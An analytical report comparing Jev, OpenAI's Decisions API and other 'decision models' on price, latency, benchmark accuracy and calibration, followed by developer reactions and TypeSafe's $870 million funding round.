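| Clef | Text, up to four images | 64 questions | $0.240 | 209 ms median | Open | Cloudflare's network or the user's own hardware |

Microsoft and Amazon have since released newer versions, and Cloudflare also offers the smaller Clef-flash at $0.038.

### What a million requests cost

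Suppose a company sends a million requests of 500 tokens each, or 500 million tokens in total. TypeSafe would charge $21, at $0.042 per million tokens, and OpenAI would charge $50, at $0.10 per million. Microsoft would charge $21, the same as TypeSafe, and Cloudflare would charge $120 for Clef or $19 for Clef-flash.

Real requests are often longer. In *What Is Jev? Why Is Everyone Crazy About It?*, Karo (2026) measured a cost of $0.000126 for a request with four questions, which corresponds to 3,000 tokens at Jev's price. A million such requests would cost $126 on Jev and about $300 on the Decisions API.

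OpenAI's discount for cached input can reverse the order. If a share c of the input repeats earlier requests, the two prices are equal when

0.10(1 − c) + 0.01c = 0.042,

which gives c = 0.058 / 0.09, or about 64%. Above that share the Decisions API is cheaper. The calculation assumes that both services count the same number of tokens and that TypeSafe gives no discount for repeated input. A developer should confirm the second point with TypeSafe before relying on it.

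The break-even share may be higher, because OpenAI's price list for GPT-6 Luna also includes a rate of $0.125 per million tokens for "cache writes", the charge for storing input so that later requests can reuse it. If a customer pays that rate on all new input, the break-even share rises to 72%. For a million 500-token requests in which 350 tokens are always the same, OpenAI's price is $18.50 if it bills the other 150 tokens at the ordinary rate and $22.25 if it bills them as cache writes, compared with $21 for Jev. OpenAI also adds 10% for processing in a chosen region. With that surcharge on both the ordinary and cached rates, the break-even share is 69% even without cache writes.

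The savings from caching also depend on which part of a request repeats. OpenAI describes the feature as "prompt caching for reused context", and it uses "context" to mean the material a decision is about. If the discount covers only that material, a support desk that asks the same questions about each new message would save little, even if the questions are long.

An app that follows a live conversation would save much more, because it sends the whole transcript again each time a new piece arrives. After n pieces of equal length, it has sent 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 pieces, of which only n were new. The repeated share is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 67% after five pieces, 75% after seven and 88% after fifteen. This estimate leaves out the questions and assumes that OpenAI caches inputs this short, so a developer could check it against the first bill.

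The assumption of equal token counts is also doubtful. *OpenAI makes four* (2026), a post by the consultancy hev mind, gives costs for Jev and the Decisions API on the same search queries. When each request held 30 documents and 30 questions, the costs imply that OpenAI charged for about 15,500 tokens per query and TypeSafe for about 12,900. When each document had its own request, the corresponding figures were about 15,800 and 20,700. Prompt wording may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's list price is 2.4 times Jev's, but its bill was 2.9 times TypeSafe's in the first case and 1.8 times in the second.

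Some vendors charge for the same material several times. In hev mind's test, Perplexity billed the shared documents once per question, so 1,000 queries cost $11.59, compared with $1.55 on the Decisions API. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found the same practice in a task that asks 15 questions about a document. The task used about 9,000 input tokens on Drex Max v1.1, a decision model from Nace AI, and about 63,000 on GLiDE v1.2 from Fastino Labs, which reads and bills the document again for every question. GLiDE's price per token is a third higher than Drex Max's, but it cost nearly eight times as much to run.

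Clef was the most expensive decision model there, at $859 per million tasks. At its list price, that works out to about 3,600 tokens per task. With the same number of tokens per task, a million tasks would cost about $150 on Jev and $360 on the Decisions API.

### Why the published response times can't be ranked

OpenAI's figure of about 150 ms falls inside TypeSafe's range of 70 to 500 ms. Independent tests don't settle which service is faster, because their results for Jev alone differ almost sixfold.

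| Source | Jev's time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 92 ms per task | Jev 1.14, on the firm's own tasks |
| hev mind | 223 ms median, 1,419 ms p95 | 30 documents and 30 questions per request, from a laptop |
| Jevals | 440–480 ms median | Jev 1.13 |
| Cloudflare | 524 ms median, 536 ms p95 | Cloudflare's comparison with Clef |

These testers used different versions, inputs and locations. Any one of these differences can change the measured latency by more than the gap between OpenAI's figure and the middle of TypeSafe's range. A distant server can add 100 ms or more, and a very long input can add over a second.

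The choice of percentile can change which service looks faster. In tests with 30 documents and 30 questions per request, hev mind recorded a lower median time for Jev than for the Decisions API (223 ms against 346 ms), but a higher p95 (1,419 ms against 855 ms). Neither difference matters to a shop that sorts products overnight. The p95 would matter for a voice app, because one answer in 20 takes at least that long. But hev mind timed Jev from a laptop and OpenAI's service from another computer, in separate sessions, so these figures don't give a fair ranking.

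Speed comparisons across many models are hard to interpret when the models run in different places. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) timed Jev over the internet and open models on a dedicated Nvidia H100 chip in the same place as the test software, and warns that its figures compare deployments, not models. *General Decision Models* (2026) also ran the open models locally and reached Jev through its hosted service, but it controls for input length by spreading 200 test questions over six length groups, up to 16,000 tokens.

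A developer can get a usable comparison of response times with a small program that sends the same requests to both services in turn, from the server where the application will run. A few dozen requests are enough to estimate the median. Estimating p95 takes about 1,000, because only 50 of those will be slower than the p95 time. The program should run at both busy and quiet times of day.

### Jev and the Decisions API on the same tasks

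Two outside tests put Jev and the Decisions API through the same work, and they disagree about which is better.

hev mind's test, published the day after OpenAI opened its beta, was about search. A keyword search called BM25 first finds 30 documents for each query. The decision model then judges how relevant they are, and software sorts them by its answers, a step known as reranking. The 923 queries came from three public collections that deal with scientific claims, nutrition and finance.

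The measure, nDCG@10, is higher when a model puts relevant documents nearer the top of its first ten results. In its simplest form, a relevant document in position r adds 1/log₂(r + 1) to the total, so one in first place adds 1, one in third adds 0.5 and one in tenth adds 0.29. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1.

| Method | Average nDCG@10 | Cost per 1,000 queries |
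|---|---|---|
| Jev, one request per document | 0.502 | $0.87 |
| Jev, 30 yes/no questions in one request | 0.501 | $0.54 |
| Decisions API, one choice among 30 documents | 0.472 | $0.92 |
| Decisions API, 30 yes/no questions in one request | 0.450 | $1.55 |
| Decisions API, one request per document | 0.441 | $1.58 |
| Keyword order, no model | 0.404 | |

Jev ordered the results better and cost less. It improved on the keyword order by 0.097, compared with 0.068 for OpenAI's best method. Jev's lead on each of the three collections was larger than chance would explain. On the nutrition queries, no way of using the Decisions API clearly beat keyword search.

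The wording of the request mattered nearly as much as the choice of vendor. OpenAI's model did best when it divided its probability among the 30 documents, and worse when it judged each one separately. Clef-flash scored 0.498 with one request per document, about as good as Jev, but 0.329 when it chose among all 30, which is worse than using no model.

hev mind had no model of its own in the test, but the set-up probably didn't show OpenAI's service at its best. The prompt came from earlier tests of other models, and hev mind didn't tune it for the Decisions API. OpenAI's interface has no separate field for describing what counts as true or false, so those criteria had to go into the question. The beta also refused to answer some of the choice questions. Better wording or the later general release might close some of the gap.

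Two of the five models built only for reranking did at least as well as Jev. One of them, Voyage rerank-3, matched Jev on both score and price, at 0.504 and $0.50 per 1,000 queries. A company that only wants to sort search results doesn't particularly need a decision model.

Saha got the opposite result on a different task, using 100 logs of an AI agent that handles apartment leasing. People had marked each log as a pass or a failure. In a failure, the agent might have failed to book a viewing or to hand a customer over to a person. Six decision models then estimated the probability that each log was a failure, and the Decisions API was best at separating failures from passes.

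Saha's minimum standard for using a model to raise alerts was that at least 80% of the logs it flags should be real failures, and that it should catch at least 80% of all failures. Perplexity's model, Liquid's d1-ultra and the Decisions API could meet both conditions at some threshold, but Jev, Clef-flash and Liquid's smaller d1 couldn't at any.

However, the sample of 100 logs is small. If half were failures, a model that caught 80% of them could have a true catch rate of about 69% to 91%. Jev may have missed the standard by less than this margin of error. Saha's co-author, Hamel Husain, teaches a paid course on evaluating AI systems and sells none of the models, so there is no obvious reason for the test to favour OpenAI.

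The two results can both be right. In the search test, the model judges whether a document fits a query. A leasing log may contain a long series of messages and actions, and the model has to find the message or action that went wrong. GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model, might be better at following such a sequence, but this is a guess, and two tests are too few to confirm it. Neither test shows that Jev or the Decisions API is more accurate in general, and both took place before OpenAI's general release on 22 October.

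Saha's test also shows how a bad threshold can make a good model look useless. Suppose a model assigns a 0.40 probability of failure to every log that failed and 0.10 to every log that passed. It separates the two groups perfectly, but flags nothing at the default threshold of 0.50. Saha therefore recommends choosing a threshold on part of the labelled data and measuring the result on the rest, then repeating this five times with different parts. Choosing the threshold and measuring the result on the same 100 logs would make every model look better than it is.

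### Rankings that count price and speed

Public rankings such as JevBench cover more models, but a single score can hide why a model ranked first. Benchmark Heaven, a website that compares AI models and their prices, wrote JevBench and ran it on 21 systems. Each made 534 decisions, 220 of them hard. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) gives the results for 20 September, before OpenAI had announced its service.

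The JevBench Score combines intelligence (I), calibration (C), speed (S) and cost (K), each on a scale where higher is better:

score = (I × C × S × K)^(1/4).

The formula multiplies the four parts, so one weak part lowers the whole score. The last column below is calculated from Benchmark Heaven's figures and leaves out speed and cost.

| System | I | C | S | K | JevBench Score | √(I × C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
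| Jev 1.13.0 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 52 | 75.4 | 86 |
| Laya | 63 | 62 | 71 | 86 | 70.1 | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low reasoning | 97 | 90 | 78 | 28 | 66.2 | 93 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96 | 97 | 72 | 17 | 57.8 | 96 |

Jev came first and Laya fourth. The two language models gave better answers and better probabilities than Jev, but ranked below it mainly because they cost 6 and 15 times as much per decision. Cost should count heavily for a company that sorts a million emails a day, but a company that processes 500 insurance claims a day can ignore the difference, because it would spend about 2 cents a day on Jev and 30 cents on DeepSeek.

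PyTorchKR reports that by 5 October two open models, Cygnet (73.7) and Winnow-12B (73.2), had passed Jev (72.1) on JevBench. Jev still led the Decision Index, run by an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, with 57.91 points to 57.44 for the nearest open model. That ranking covered 70 models and 38 benchmarks. *JEV-as-a-Judge* notes that Jev was third there as well when a new edition came out two days later. Both rankings use English data, so a company with customers in Korea or Spain has to run its own tests.

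Other studies have also found that open models have caught up with Jev in accuracy. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested how well models assess AI-written text, for example by picking the better of two answers or spotting invented facts. Jev was right in 88.3% of 4,850 cases. Six open models scored so close to Jev that chance could explain the difference, and the best of them reached 89.0%.

*Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 88.0% for Jev on seven public datasets, against 88.2% and 89.4% for two versions of Jeff, an open model that its authors trained. They had an interest in that result. The average can also mislead, because 7,800 of the 9,212 questions came from one dataset, leaving only about 235 for each of the other six. On the large dataset, Jeff's lead was about two percentage points, clearly more than chance. The general finding is still believable because researchers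 with different interests got very similar results on different tasks.

Artificial Analysis takes a different approach in the second version of its own Decision Index, which shares its name with Hugging Face's but is a separate test. It published the index on 8 November. It leaves price and speed out of the score and counts both accuracy and the quality of the probabilities. If the model gives its chosen answer a probability p, the score for one question is

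50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²),

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 0.9 scores 99.5 and a right answer at 0.6 scores 92. A wrong answer scores 9.5 at 0.9 and 32 at 0.6. A model therefore loses little by being cautious when it is right and a lot by being sure when it is wrong.

The formula erased Clef's lead over a cheaper model, Celeris-1.1 Decision. In a test with 1,500 private documents, such as receipts and CVs, Clef answered all 15 questions correctly for 36% of the documents and Celeris for 24%. But Clef was overconfident more often, and both ended up with about 54.5 points. Celeris costs $14 per million tasks across the index, about a sixtieth of what Clef costs.

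Small errors also add up quickly in this test. Drex Max got 97% of the single answers right, but it got all 15 right only 63% of the time, which is the rate expected if its errors were independent (0.97¹⁵). Developers who split a judgment into many small questions, as TypeSafe recommends, can expect the same effect.

The best decision model on the index, Drex Max, scored 73. Two language models that reason before they answer scored higher, Claude Haiku 5.5 with 77 and GPT-6 Luna with 76. With reasoning, Luna took 11.3 seconds per task, compared with 0.275 seconds for Drex Max, and cost 15 times as much. OpenAI's Decisions API runs on the same Luna model but gives it almost no time to reason, so the score of 76 doesn't apply to the API.

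Artificial Analysis has an advantage over most other testers because 45% of its index uses private data that vendors can't train on. Another 15% follows a benchmark that TypeSafe designed, so the company had a small influence on the index.

### How far to trust each model's probabilities

Most of the outside evidence on calibration is about Jev, and it shows that Jev's probabilities are often too high. In the banking test by Islam, a data engineer at the consultancy Verne, 97.5% of the answers that Jev gave a probability of 1.00 were right. *Beyond Ranking* (Lin, 2026) found a much larger gap in search. Only 66% of the query-document pairs that Jev gave a relevance above 0.9 were relevant according to human assessors.

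Even a gap of 2.5 percentage points can be expensive. Suppose a wrong category costs a bank $100 and having a person check an answer costs $1. The software should then act alone only if the probability that its answer is right is above 0.99. An answer at 1.00 passes, but at Islam's error rate of 2.5% its expected cost is $2.50. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of early studies, reports that Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01 and end at 1.00, so the bank can't solve this with a stricter threshold. An almost certain answer can get the same 1.00 as one that is only very likely. Recalibration would lower the probabilities of all these answers together, and a person would have to check every one.

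For less extreme cases, recalibration works well and needs few labels. Islam cut Jev's calibration error by a third with one temperature fitted on 50 labelled messages. Lin fitted two numbers on 2,257 pairs from one year's search test and applied them to another year's pairs, which removed much of the overconfidence on the new queries. Software that used the corrected probabilities to decide how many documents to show for each query did better than software that always showed ten.

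In hev mind's test, OpenAI's probabilities were close to zero for many relevant documents. Software using Jev could drop every document below 0.1 and lose almost no relevant ones. On the scientific queries, the same rule applied to the Decisions API kept 5.7% of the documents and threw away 26% of the relevant ones. A company that moves from Jev to OpenAI therefore has to reset its thresholds, even though both services return probabilities for the same questions.

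The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, can look good despite this problem. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The Decisions API had a low score of 0.026 on those queries, but nearly all of the documents were irrelevant. If one document in 30 is relevant, a model that gives all 30 a probability of zero scores 1/30, or 0.033, without finding the relevant one. As with Datadog's risk checks, developers also need to know how many of the real cases the model missed.

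Clef often changes its answer when a question is asked in an equivalent form. Artificial Analysis asked models 120 questions and then repeated them with changes such as reordering the options or turning a yes/no question into its opposite. Clef kept the same answer on 67% of the questions, Drex Max on 91% and Mammoth 27B, from the AI company Baseten, on 99%. Mammoth's result is partly due to how often it answered "don't know". A threshold tuned for Clef may not hold if someone reorders the options.

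Jev isn't perfectly repeatable either, even when the request is identical. *Typed Decision Models* cites one study in which 4 of 510 answers changed on a second run and another in which at most 1.33% of decisions did. That is too little to affect most uses, but a bank that may have to explain a decision later should store the answer rather than count on getting it again.

Researchers disagree about whether decision models give better probabilities than language models. *General Decision Models* reports that the strongest decision models were better calibrated than every language model in its test, including GPT-6 Luna with reasoning switched off. On JevBench, DeepSeek and an older version of Luna scored well ahead of Jev. The two tests used different questions, model versions and ways of getting a probability from a language model. *General Decision Models* also tested two decision models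 that its own authors had trained, while Benchmark Heaven entered none of its own in JevBench.

A company can try several models on its own cases for very little money. Running Islam's 1,232 messages through Jev cost 9.4 cents, and even at Clef's price it would cost about 54 cents. Having people label the messages is the expensive part. The company can use the same labels to compare the models, correct their probabilities and choose a threshold, provided it keeps some aside for the final check.

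## How developers responded

Developers who had built tools for Jev quickly adapted them to OpenAI's Decisions API. On 6 October, the day the public beta opened, Willison released a command-line plugin for the API, modelled on his Jev plugin. He judged the two interfaces very similar, at least in concept. Switching therefore takes little code, and most of the work is checking that the new model's probabilities still lead to the right actions.

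### One question, written for both services

*Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai* (Levin, 2026) gives a yes/no question for sorting support tickets. The table shows how a developer could ask each service this question.

| Part of the request | Jev | Decisions API |
|---|---|---|
| Model | jev-latest | gpt-6-luna |
| Material | The ticket, as "state" | The ticket, as "context" |
| Question type | noul | predicate |
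| Question | Is this message about billing? | Is this message about billing? Answer yes if it is about charges, invoices, payments or refunds, and no if it is about anything else. |
| What counts as yes | About charges, invoices, payments or refunds | Included in the question |
| What counts as no | About anything else | Included in the question |
| Answer | Probability of yes | Probability of yes |

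The developer also changes the web address and the access key. Only the criteria require some thought, because the developer has to move them into the question. hev mind did this for its search test and first tried the wording on 20 practice queries.

Some code libraries for calling models make switching even easier. Ibryam shows a request to Jev through one of them, Vercel's AI SDK, which has its own name for a yes/no question, "boolean". Developers who use such a library can switch to another decision model it supports by changing little more than the model's name.

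The convenience can hide differences between the models. Levin's vsql-ai is an extension that lets a MySQL-compatible database call Jev, the Decisions API or Google's Gemini Decision 1. For one ticket, Gemini returned 0.853 as both the probability and the "confidence". Jev returns no confidence for a yes/no question and calculates it differently for a choice. A program that acts on "confidence" could therefore keep running after a switch to another model while using a number that means something different.

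### Setting the threshold again

OpenAI advises developers to set thresholds with labelled examples from their own application. Levin shows why with 20 invented tickets, ten of them about billing. At a threshold of 0.50, Gemini Decision 1 finds eight of the billing tickets but misses a question about users beyond the plan's limit (0.415) and a request for last year's statements for an audit (0.406). A threshold of 0.35 catches all ten and still leaves out a ticket about moving an account to another company (0.28).

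That threshold applies only to Gemini, since another model might give the audit request 0.20 or 0.70. In hev mind's search test, Jev's threshold did not carry over to the Decisions API.

Levin considers 20 tickets enough to show the method but too few to choose a real threshold. A model that finds eight out of ten billing tickets could have a true catch rate between about 44% and 97%. Levin recommends at least 100 to 150 labelled cases for each answer. With 100 billing tickets, an observed rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

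A company may already have labels, such as a record of which team resolved each ticket, but Levin warns that these must be correct answers to the same question. If a ticket about a login fault went to the billing team by mistake and that team fixed it, the record would label the ticket wrongly.

Once the tickets are labeled, the developer runs the new model on them, stores its probabilities next to the old ones and picks a new threshold. Saha points out that picking a threshold needs no further requests, because software can try any number of them on the stored probabilities. Many developers skip this step, and Saha has noticed people using the default of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task.

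At 30 seconds a ticket, labelling 300 tickets takes two and a half hours. A company that did this for Jev can reuse the labels to test OpenAI's service, and at 210 tokens per ticket the test would cost less than a cent. Thresholds therefore make switching riskier than a company might expect from the similar interfaces, but a careful company can still change suppliers.

### Switching, staying or using both

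Public accounts of a live product switching between Jev and the Decisions API are hard to find. Most developers who wrote about both services compared them or supported both in their software. Willison has a plugin for each, and Levin's extension lets users choose among three suppliers.

hev mind called OpenAI's service a credible fourth decision model that trailed the other three it had tested. Those results give a developer with a search product on Jev no reason to leave. They don't give users of OpenAI's text models much reason to move either, at least for better rankings. On the scientific queries, the older GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well by ranking the whole list as an ordinary language model. Its averages on the other two collections were slightly higher than those of the Decisions API, though hev mind no longer had the data to check whether chance explained that.

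Saha's test on a leasing agent's logs favoured OpenAI, so a company with both kinds of task might reasonably use both services. Price alone is a weaker reason to do so. If a company sends a million requests of 500 tokens each and only a tenth of them need OpenAI's image input, sending the other 900,000 to Jev costs $18.90 instead of $45. The saving of about $26 would hardly cover the cost of maintaining a second set of thresholds.

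### Is it just a classifier?

Jev's launch drew mockery as well as excitement. Hume quotes a post on X: "12 million views for a JSON classifier? Yeah, we're in a bubble." Jev is a JSON classifier, so the dispute is about whether it is a useful new kind.

Hume replies that companies already use language models for fraud screening, moderation and risk assessment, where they pay for unneeded text and get unchecked confidence figures. In his invented example, a decision model scores a ticket 0.91 for the payments team and 0.42 for urgent escalation. The software can send the ticket to payments at once and apply a separate rule to the escalation, though the argument depends on the 0.91 being about right.

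Goedecke (2026), in *Jev means structured output is interesting again*, takes a position between the two. He thinks Jev is not very different from a language model that has to answer in a fixed format, but he likes the interface and hopes it spreads. He also stresses how general Jev is. Engineers could already train a neural network to play Doom, but that network couldn't then sort support tickets. This generality also separates a decision model from an ordinary trained classifier. Researchers have long called it zero-shot classification, so the idea isn't new, but decision models make it convenient to use.

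Jev will answer without labelled data, but a company needs some labels before it can safely let software act on the answers. Following Levin's advice would take 200 to 300 labels for a yes/no question and at least 7,700 for 77 banking categories, which is enough to train an ordinary classifier. Correcting all the probabilities together takes far fewer, and Islam got a clear improvement with 50. A few dozen or a few hundred labels can therefore make a decision model useful, even when they are too few to train a good classifier.

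### Ewerlöf on hallucination and open models

On 19 October, Ewerlöf (2026) accepted in *The rise and fall of Jev hype* that Jev is interesting because it works without much training data, but argued that the marketing had gone far beyond that. He mainly criticised the claim that Jev "can't hallucinate", which in his view only means that the output has the permitted format. He added that a language model can offer the same guarantee if a program checks each reply and asks again when the format is wrong.

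He is right about this, but such a loop takes extra time. If a share f of replies has the wrong format and each attempt fails independently, the program needs 1 / (1 − f) attempts on average. Rafe and Das's test program couldn't read 160 of one language model's 600 replies. At that rate a program would need 1.36 attempts per answer, and more if the model kept making the same mistake.

Ewerlöf also writes that Jev is wrong more often than conventional language models. In TypeSafe's own test, Jev agreed with the reference answers less often than Claude Opus 5 but slightly more often than the small GPT model Luna.

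Ewerlöf's other large claim is that open models now serve most uses. He presents this as a belief and gives no usage figures. It is much better supported that they *could*, since several open models match Jev's accuracy in independent tests. But a company with a few thousand decisions a day would usually pay more for a server than for Jev. Ewerlöf also mistakenly describes Jev as a model that people can run locally, though TypeSafe has not released the weights.

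He may be right that the excitement about Jev faded within about a month, though he admits he is speculating about why. Interest in decision models as a category lasted longer, and Amazon and Microsoft released new ones in November. By then, Jev's name had become a label for competing products. Levin's article on 1 December still has "Jev-Style" in its title, although its worked example uses Google's model.

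### Rao on answers without reasons

Rao, who works at the software company Persistent Systems, raised a different problem in November. He asked several types of model whether it would rain that day, without naming a place. An ordinary language model can ask for the location or state its assumptions, but a decision model returns an answer even when the location is missing. Rao therefore argues that developers have to work out in advance what information a question requires and include all of it in the context.

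Jev answers a yes/no question with a probability, which can express uncertainty, so Rao overstates his point when he describes the answer as true or false. Willison explains that TypeSafe's name for this question type, "noul", is short for Bernoulli, after the distribution that describes a yes/no event by its probability.

The probability still doesn't solve the problem Rao raised. An answer of 0.30 might be a forecast of a 30% chance of rain in Madrid, or the model might lack the information to tell which city the question is about. The application would treat the two alike. Developers can reduce the risk by adding a second question, such as whether the material names a place, and discarding the first answer if the second is no. Rao does recommend decision models for sorting support tickets and for comparing a chatbot's replies with prepared correct answers. In both tasks, the text contains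 most of the necessary information.

Developers can also learn something about why a model gave an answer, even though it gives no reasons. To see what made an email look like spam, they can send it repeatedly, leaving out a different sentence each time. If removing the sentence with a link lowers the probability of spam from 0.95 to 0.40, that sentence mattered. For an email of 20 sentences and 300 tokens, the 20 requests would cost about a fortieth of a cent on Jev. The method can fail when either of two sentences would be enough on its own, because removing just one changes nothing.

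Willison thinks structured experiments matter even more for decision models than for language models, and notes that hundreds or thousands of test requests cost only a few cents. He still expects hidden bias to be tricky to find this way.

### What a Minecraft test showed about demonstrations

Many people first saw Jev in videos of it playing games. In a Minecraft test by Chinese reviewers, Jev had only one option in 250 of its 274 decisions (91%), so the program around it had in effect already made those decisions. When there is only one option, a model can't choose wrongly and always gives that option a probability of 1.

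Success in such a game shows very little about the model. If each of the other 24 decisions had two options, a program that picked at random would get about 12 right. Counting the 250 forced moves as correct, it would score about 262 out of 274, or 96%.

The Doom demonstration is good evidence that Jev is fast enough for the game, which requires an answer several times a second. Goedecke considers it the most compelling example of Jev's speed. But developers also decided which questions Jev would face, such as whether to hold the trigger or which key to press for a given goal. To measure how well Jev plays, someone would have to replace its answers with random picks from the same options and compare the results.

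### From posts and plugins to production use

Most of the public response to both products consists of posts, plugins and tutorials, which show that developers were curious and that the products were easy to try. Ganglani (2026), in *OpenAI Decisions API Tutorial [2026]*, offered a "production-first" guide to gating, batching and escalating decisions within about a day of the beta's opening, when hardly anyone could have had production experience with it. Botmonster Tech counted more than 3,000 code projects for Jev in its first five days, which also shows that developers were curious and could try it easily.

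Reports from companies are stronger, but some describe trials. Box's statement in *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* gives results from an evaluation on 30 cases, while Sierra's mentions customer outcomes, which suggests live use. For Jev, the best-documented case is still the recruitment company Jack & Jill, which shows that Jev can work in a real product but not how many other customers rely on it.

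Vercel's record adoption figures cover only Jev's first day on the company's gateway, almost two weeks before OpenAI's preview. Public usage figures for October to December are scarce. The Decisions API uses the same model name as GPT-6 Luna's text service, so a gateway's ranking by model could mix decisions with ordinary text generation. It would also miss customers who connect to OpenAI directly.

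Ranking models by tokens can also mislead, because a model such as Perplexity's, which can bill shared material again for every question, could rank first while making fewer decisions than Jev. Gateways also can't count the requests that companies send to open models on their own servers, so even complete gateway data couldn't show whether Ewerlöf is right about who serves most uses.

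## TypeSafe's $870 million round and its backers' case

On 9 October 2026, three days after OpenAI opened the beta of its Decisions API, TypeSafe announced that it had raised $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. The other investors were Sequoia Capital, DCVC and unnamed angel investors, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Jev creator TypeSafe closes $870M round at $7.5B valuation*. DCVC already owned part of TypeSafe, which had previously raised $40 million in seed funding.

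If the $7.5 billion valuation includes the new money, the investors bought 11.6% of TypeSafe and valued the existing business at $6.63 billion. If it doesn't, they bought 10.4%. TypeSafe's only product had been on sale for 24 days at the time.

### The talks began before OpenAI's preview

TypeSafe was already negotiating the round before OpenAI announced anything, although the dates make it look like a reply. Around 25 September, The Information's *Jev Fervor Leads to Talk of Big Valuation Boost* reported that TypeSafe had started talking to investors about raising $1 billion or more. OpenAI previewed its service on 29 September. According to 潘, in *a16z领投，AI决策模型Jev爆火数周即完成8.7亿融资，估值75亿美元*, a Chinese article based largely on Bloomberg's reporting, Almeida attributed the speed of the deal to Jev's launch video, which he said had spread widely and brought in executives, developers and investors.

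The final sum was smaller than the one The Information had reported. OpenAI's preview may have made investors more cautious, but TypeSafe may have decided to sell less of the company, or the first figure may have been only a hope. The investors could have committed before or after 29 September, so the size of the round is poor evidence of what they thought of OpenAI's product.

Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in OpenAI, as 杨 (2026) notes in *决策模型 Jev 爆火，开发商 TypeSafe AI 估值已达 75 亿美元*. The firm can profit if either company does well, so its investment in TypeSafe isn't a bet that OpenAI will fail.

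### What the investors think they bought

Andreessen Horowitz begins its argument by asking, in a podcast with Almeida, why there is so little automation when AI has become so capable. Almeida answers, as he did at Jev's launch, that models are too unreliable. He told interviewers that a model that is Einstein 95% of the time and Mr Bean the other 5% is useless for automation. The same objection applies to Jev except on tasks where its probabilities are reliable.

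Almeida also told Shao that once AI has transformed the economy, he expects the vast majority of requests to models to come from software rather than people. If he is right, the market for quick, cheap answers that a program can read could become much larger than the market for chat. But every company that sells decision models would benefit from that, so it is a better argument for the category than for TypeSafe.

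Martin Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who is joining TypeSafe's board, bases his case on developers' behaviour. 潘 reports his view that the industry already had a "Jev-shaped" gap, because developers say they had long been trying, with poor results, to do what Jev does. There is good evidence for this, since companies were paying for language models to write out simple classifications long before Jev, and Vercel's figures show how quickly developers tried Jev.

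Casado compares TypeSafe with Cursor, a coding tool that his firm backed early and that SpaceX bought this year for $60 billion. He says Cursor helps developers produce more software, while TypeSafe helps them build better software at lower cost. Cursor is an encouraging precedent because it grew quickly even though the large AI companies sold their own coding tools. But programmers work inside Cursor for hours a day and get used to it. A company's software calls Jev at a web address, so the company could replace it without most of its staff noticing.

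### What the money is for

In its announcement, *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026), TypeSafe AI promises developers more models and "the best infrastructure for building smart software". It also promises businesses the "enterprise features" they have asked for, but doesn't list them. 潘 adds that TypeSafe will spend the money on wider deployment, hiring and computing power. The company had just over 20 employees at the time and relied on Modal Labs, which runs AI models for other companies, to handle the surge in demand after launch.

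Salaries alone could hardly use up this much money. If TypeSafe employed 200 people at $500,000 a year each, it would spend $100 million a year on them, and the $870 million would last almost nine years. Even if the company spent its whole seed round during its two years of secret work, that was only $20 million a year, and at that rate the new money would last more than 40 years. TypeSafe must therefore be planning to spend far more on computing, or to keep a large reserve.

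Before the deal, Casado had described almost exactly this kind of company in an August podcast, which 龙 summarises in *知名风投a16z：过去75年的“创新方法论”，AI已经彻底改写*. He said that twenty years ago a ten-person startup could not have used $1 billion. Ten years ago it would have hired engineers, and the extra people would have slowed the work. Now, he argued, 20 people can spend $1 billion effectively because they can turn it directly into computing power and better models.

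This is a reasonable description of companies that train the largest language models, but it is less clear that it fits decision models. The larger versions of Kev cost about $475 to train, and several open models now match Jev's accuracy. TypeSafe could use the money to train a much better model, but nobody has yet shown that decision models keep improving enough with more spending to justify hundreds of millions of dollars.

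### A third of the Fortune 500

TypeSafe wrote that day that "a third of the Fortune 500 are getting their Jev on," which would be about 167 of the 500 US companies with the highest revenue. Deutscher reported that these companies had "adopted" Jev, which sounds firmer than TypeSafe's joking phrase. TypeSafe declined to name any of them.

The claim could mean that 167 companies run Jev in live products, that a team in each has tested it, or only that someone with a company email address has opened an account. The last of these is easy to reach. Suppose a large company has 500 programmers and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having tried Jev. The probability that at least one of them has is

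1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

A third of the Fortune 500 could therefore have a Jev user even if fewer than one programmer in a thousand had ever sent it a request. The calculation is rough because programmers influence each other, but very large companies will show up early in almost any count of this kind.

Widespread live use is much less likely after 24 days. A large company normally checks a new supplier's security and agrees a contract before sending it customer data, which often takes months. Some of the 167 may have moved faster through a reseller they already used. A count of companies with a paid contract, or of those that spent more than $1,000 in a month, would be far more informative.

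TypeSafe also wrote that it had already saved customers "millions of dollars in production". This is plausible if some of them had been using expensive models. In TypeSafe's workflow test, Claude Opus 5 cost about 17.6 cents more per case than Jev, so customers would save $2 million by moving 11.4 million cases to Jev. Customers using the much cheaper Luna would have to move about 690 million cases to save as much.

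### How many tokens make a large business

Jev's low price attracts customers, but it also means that TypeSafe has to process an enormous amount of text to earn much. At $0.042 per million input tokens, and with free output, yearly revenue of $100 million requires

$100 million ÷ $0.042 per million tokens ≈ 2.4 quadrillion tokens,

or 6.5 trillion a day. If an average request has 500 tokens, that is 13 billion requests a day.

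The recruitment company Jack & Jill pays about 54 cents to score all the candidates for one job with Jev. At that price, TypeSafe would have to score candidates for about 185 million job openings a year to bring in $100 million.

The one figure TypeSafe has published for its actual volume is trillions of tokens a day, which 潘 and 杨 both report. The table shows how much revenue different readings of "trillions" would imply at the list price, and how many years of that revenue would equal the $7.5 billion valuation.

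| Tokens per day | Yearly revenue | Valuation as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | $31 million | 245 |
| 5 trillion | $77 million | 98 |
| 6.5 trillion | $100 million | 75 |
| 9 trillion | $138 million | 54 |
| 49 trillion | $750 million | 10 |

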